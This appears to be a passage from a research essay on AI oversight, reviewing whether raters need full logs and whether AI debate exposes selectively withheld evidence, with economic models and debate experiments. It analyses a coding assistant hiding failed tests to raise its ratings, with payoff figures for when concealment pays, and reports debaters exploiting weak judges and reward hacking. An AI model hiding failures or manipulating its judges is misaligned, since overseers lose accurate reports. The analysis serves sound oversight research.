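The assistant in training is a poor choice for deciding what raters see, because training reinforces any omission that raises its rating, even a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues defend omissions by an assistant that already shares the person's goals, but RLHF is meant to produce that assistant and can't assume it from the start.

Developers are better placed to decide, but they need a measure of error that doesn't come from the ratings themselves. The emails and images had known answers, but an expert who has read the full record would have to judge the chatbot answers. If a developer instead counted a judgment as correct whenever it matched other raters' labels, it would value disclosures for making raters agree. Showing a rater a failed test that most others had never seen could then count as harmful, because it might lead that rater to disagree with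 them.

Raters could choose what to see by asking for it, but they can't ask for a test result they don't know exists. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems reveal when they have withheld something and let users override the decision to withhold it. For a coding assistant, the testing software could list every test that ran and let the rater open any result.

A user might want a three-sentence summary of a finished program, but the rater whose label will train the assistant needs the log. A developer can give users the short version and still have raters judge a random share of the same tasks with the full record, storing what each rater saw alongside the label. Comparing the labels made with and without the full record against expert verdicts would show which kinds of cases justify using the full record.

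The developer needs that random share even if raters can open the log whenever they like. Suppose raters open it for the 20% of answers that look suspicious, and approve half of those and 80% of the rest. The answers that prompted raters to open the log were probably worse to begin with, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure the effect of reading it.

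## Whether opposing presenters correct selective evidence

A presenter who leaves out bad news risks being corrected by an opponent who has the same information. Courts rely on this, and in 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using it to train AI. In their method, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. If a coding assistant's summary omitted a failed test, an opponent that had read the same log could point it out. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

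### When a rival can replace scepticism

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. Such a receiver can assume that withheld facts are unfavorable to the party withholding them, which gives even a single party a reason to disclose them. If the receiver is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can still help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

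Opposed interests can lead to a correct decision even when the receiver takes whatever is disclosed at face value. In a simple case, two parties hold the same complete evidence, can't falsify it, and want opposite decisions. The receiver would decide correctly after seeing all the evidence. Any other decision would be worse for one of the parties, and that party can prevent it by disclosing everything.

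This argument fails if both parties benefit from the same omission, as two assistants might if raters scored them jointly on whether a program looked finished. It also fails if only one of them has the log, because the other can't reveal the missing results.

### Opponents who each hold their own evidence

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study advocates who can each disclose only the evidence they own. The receiver has complete selection neglect and averages whatever evidence appears. A platform can't force anyone to disclose, but it divides exposure between the two sides before anyone knows the results. Each item has a fixed share of its side's exposure, and an owner who withholds the item loses that share.

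Suppose each side has 100 studies of a policy, drawn from the same population. In each set, 20 studies found an effect of 9 and 80 found an effect of 4, so the true average is 5. The side that wants a high estimate discloses only its 20 studies that found 9, and the side that wants a low one discloses only its 80 studies that found 4. The receiver's average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5, which is correct even though half of the evidence is missing and the receiver never asks about it.

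The errors cancel because both sides use the same cutoff. Adding a study raises the receiver's average, c, if its result is above c, and lowers it if its result is below c. One side therefore discloses everything above c and the other everything below it. The average settles where the two sides pull equally hard:

r × E[max(X₁ − c, 0)] = (1 − r) × E[max(c − X₂, 0)]

Here r is the high side's share of exposure, X₁ and X₂ are results from the high and low sides' studies, and E means the average over all of a side's studies. With equal exposure and the same population, the two sides balance at the population's mean, because deviations above and below a mean cancel. Cao and Sun prove that there is only one equilibrium decision, and that in this case it approaches the truth as the number of studies grows. Froeb and Kobayashi similarly found in 1996 that a jury that treats litigants' evidence as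 random makes the fully informed decision if both litigants produce evidence.

The cancellation fails if each side can move its unused exposure to its best items. The nines then get as much total weight as the fours, and the receiver's average rises to 6.5. Showing equal numbers of findings from each side has the same effect, even though it may look fair.

Equal exposure also fails to correct selective evidence if one side's evidence is more variable. Suppose half of the high side's studies give a result of 0 and half give 10, while the low side's give 4 or 6 equally often. Both sets average 5. With equal exposure, the high side shows only its 10s, the low side shows all its results, and the results the receiver sees average 6.7. The platform could correct this by giving the high side only a sixth of the exposure, but it would have to know in advance which side's evidence was more variable.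 In one of Cao and Sun's examples, which side's evidence is more variable depends on whether the true value is 4 or 6. Equal exposure leads to estimates of 4.3 and 5.7, and no fixed split gets both right.

Most AI debates limit each side's total words rather than giving each fact a slot that is lost if the debater withholds it. A debater can therefore use all its words on its best evidence, as in the version of the model where unused exposure moves. One side could write 100 words about the only failure in 1,000 tests while the other writes 100 words about the passes. A judge who doesn't account for this selection would need to see the test totals as well as the arguments.

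### When a second presenter makes the first say less

Competition can also hurt a receiver who reasons perfectly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers senders who may lack evidence, as in Dye's model. If disclosure is free, adding a second sender doesn't change what the first one discloses, so the receiver gains. If disclosure is costly, each sender may disclose less and rely on the other to disclose.

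Suppose a sender has evidence that a product is 60% likely to be good, and the receiver would put the chance at 50% if the sender stayed silent. The sender's payoff is the receiver's final belief, minus 0.08 if the sender discloses. If the receiver has no other source of information, disclosure raises the belief by 0.10, so the sender gains 0.02 by disclosing.

With a second source that is right 80% of the time, the receiver's belief will move from 50% to either 80% or 20% if the first sender stays silent. The first sender thinks a favorable report has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% chance, so it expects the receiver's belief to average 0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 20% = 53.6%. If the first sender discloses, the expected belief is still 60%. Disclosing now gains only 0.064, so the sender stays silent.

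The paper's theorem generalizes this example. People expect new information to bring other people's beliefs closer to their own, so a sender who knows more than the receiver can rely on the other sender, whether ally or opponent, to do some of the persuading. The receiver gains the second sender's evidence but loses some of the first's. Kartik and colleagues say the receiver can end up worse off even when the senders are opposed, though they don't print their example of this.

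A penalty for *concealing* evidence, such as a fine if an auditor finds the omission, has the opposite effect. Each sender then discloses more when the other does, and the receiver always benefits from an additional sender. This suggests that a developer who uses debate should give debaters plenty of room to present evidence and penalize proven omissions. But in the model, the senders' evidence is independent given the truth, so the result applies less directly to two AI systems reading the same log.

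### Early debates with human judges

The first experiments used difficult questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), experienced writers argued for a right or a wrong answer and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose it. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had short quotations that the writers had picked for each answer. Adding the writers' arguments didn't help further.

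Those arguments did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot study had up to five minutes for each judgment. With the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Under payment rules that encouraged them to abstain if unsure, they were right 66.7% of the time without the arguments and rebuttals and 64.7% of the time with them. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either set of payment rules.

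These judges could search the story themselves, so the debaters had little information that the judges couldn't get. Later researchers gave the text only to the debaters. Using this setup, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used it with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the Khan study, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasive skill had the opposite effect with a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains that judges agreed with stronger advisers more often and became less accurate.

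The single advisers in these comparisons argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right only 50% of the time. That is a low standard for debate to beat, because in practice the alternative is often to trust an AI system that is usually right.

Some of the benefit also comes from hearing both sides, even if neither responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports how often an AI judge chose the right answer. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after hearing one adviser, 82.2% after hearing separate arguments for both answers, and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so rebuttals may matter more there.

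### Arguments for both answers when the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that an AI system was right most of the time. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a GPT-3.5 chatbot whose answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

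In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. This study therefore tested guidance for checking an answer, not opposing arguments.

| Study | What people had | Accuracy |
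|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help (first guess) | 55% |
| 1 | Conversation with the chatbot | 69% |
| 1 | Arguments for both answers, then the conversation | 73% |
| 2 | AI answer and web research | 74% |
| 2 | AI answer, web research and suggested research questions | 73% |
| 2 | Web research alone (ten extra people) | 73% |

In both studies, the AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and no group did better on average than someone who always accepted them would have. In the first study, arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they did make people defer less to the chatbot. The conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the chatbot's answer by about five without the arguments and by about three with them.

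When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. This is the most encouraging result for opposition, but the researchers had not planned the comparison. The chatbot also sometimes switched answers. There were 72 conversations in which its initial answer was wrong but the person ended up with the right one, and in 20 of them the chatbot had argued for the right answer.

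The value of extra doubt depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose opposing arguments help people catch an additional 30% of its errors but also lead them to reject 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time, their accuracy falls by 3.25 points. Recchia and colleagues did not find such a loss on correct answers, though earlier research with AI judges did. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy if the errors people caught were the dangerous ones.

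In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. They may have treated any support for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. The suggested research questions didn't prevent this, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. This is a reason to let RLHF raters see both cases before they learn which answer the assistant prefers.

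### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about. About half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three turns each of at most 100 words. Neither had evidence that the other lacked.

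Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, who argued for either a right or a wrong claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The direct comparison between debate and a single adviser is weaker than these changes suggest, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the adviser group about 80. At those sizes, the nine-point gap in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points.

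Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it in the groups that held one. AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

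A judge can reach a bad verdict even when both debaters have the same evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. The two AI debaters both had the whole story but accused different suspects. Each opened with true facts that favored its side, then argued its case. In most debates, the researchers had one side use longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or an early emphasis meant to anchor the judge.

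These techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to show which technique worked. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure describes rhetoric already selected for persuasiveness. Training on such verdicts could amplify this bias.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In both cases, about six in ten chose the first speaker. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. A developer can avoid the problem by randomizing the order.

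Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Only 30% of judges could tell which side was using rhetorical tricks, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. These are correlations, so they don't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence or rhetorical tricks would help.

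### What an opponent needs

Opposition discourages omissions only if the opponent has the same evidence as the presenter and enough skill to find and explain what is missing. The rater must also give valid objections their proper weight. A weakness in any of these conditions can make omitting evidence worthwhile again.

Take the earlier coding assistant, whose summary scores 0 if it admits a failed test and 0.5 if it leaves the failure out. An opponent now gets a chance to reply, and raters give −1 to a summary if they accept that it hid a failure. If this happens with probability d, leaving the failure out earns an average of

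0.5 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 0.5 − 1.5 × d

The assistant does better by disclosing failures only if d, the chance that the opponent finds an omission and raters accept its objection, is above one third. An opponent that sees only the summary can't identify the failure, so d is close to zero. If the opponent has the full log and finds 60% of omissions, and raters accept half of its valid objections, then d = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The assistant still does slightly better by hiding failures in that case.

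Raters also can't always side with the opponent, because an opponent rewarded for winning will attack complete summaries too. If raters wrongly accept 10% of those attacks and give the honest summary −1 each time, honesty earns −0.1 on average, and d must be above 40% to make it worthwhile. In coding tasks, the opponent should therefore have to cite a specific log entry that the rater can open and check, which makes it easier to tell true objections from false ones.

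Carro and colleagues cite research in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters also need to be about equally persuasive, because presentation alone can shift verdicts, as the detective debates showed. Two copies of the same model have similar skills, but they may overlook the same errors.

Training could change this balance, because debaters learn what persuades a judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. In another study they cite, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI model that judged them. A developer would have to keep checking, on cases with known answers, how often raters accept true objections and false ones.
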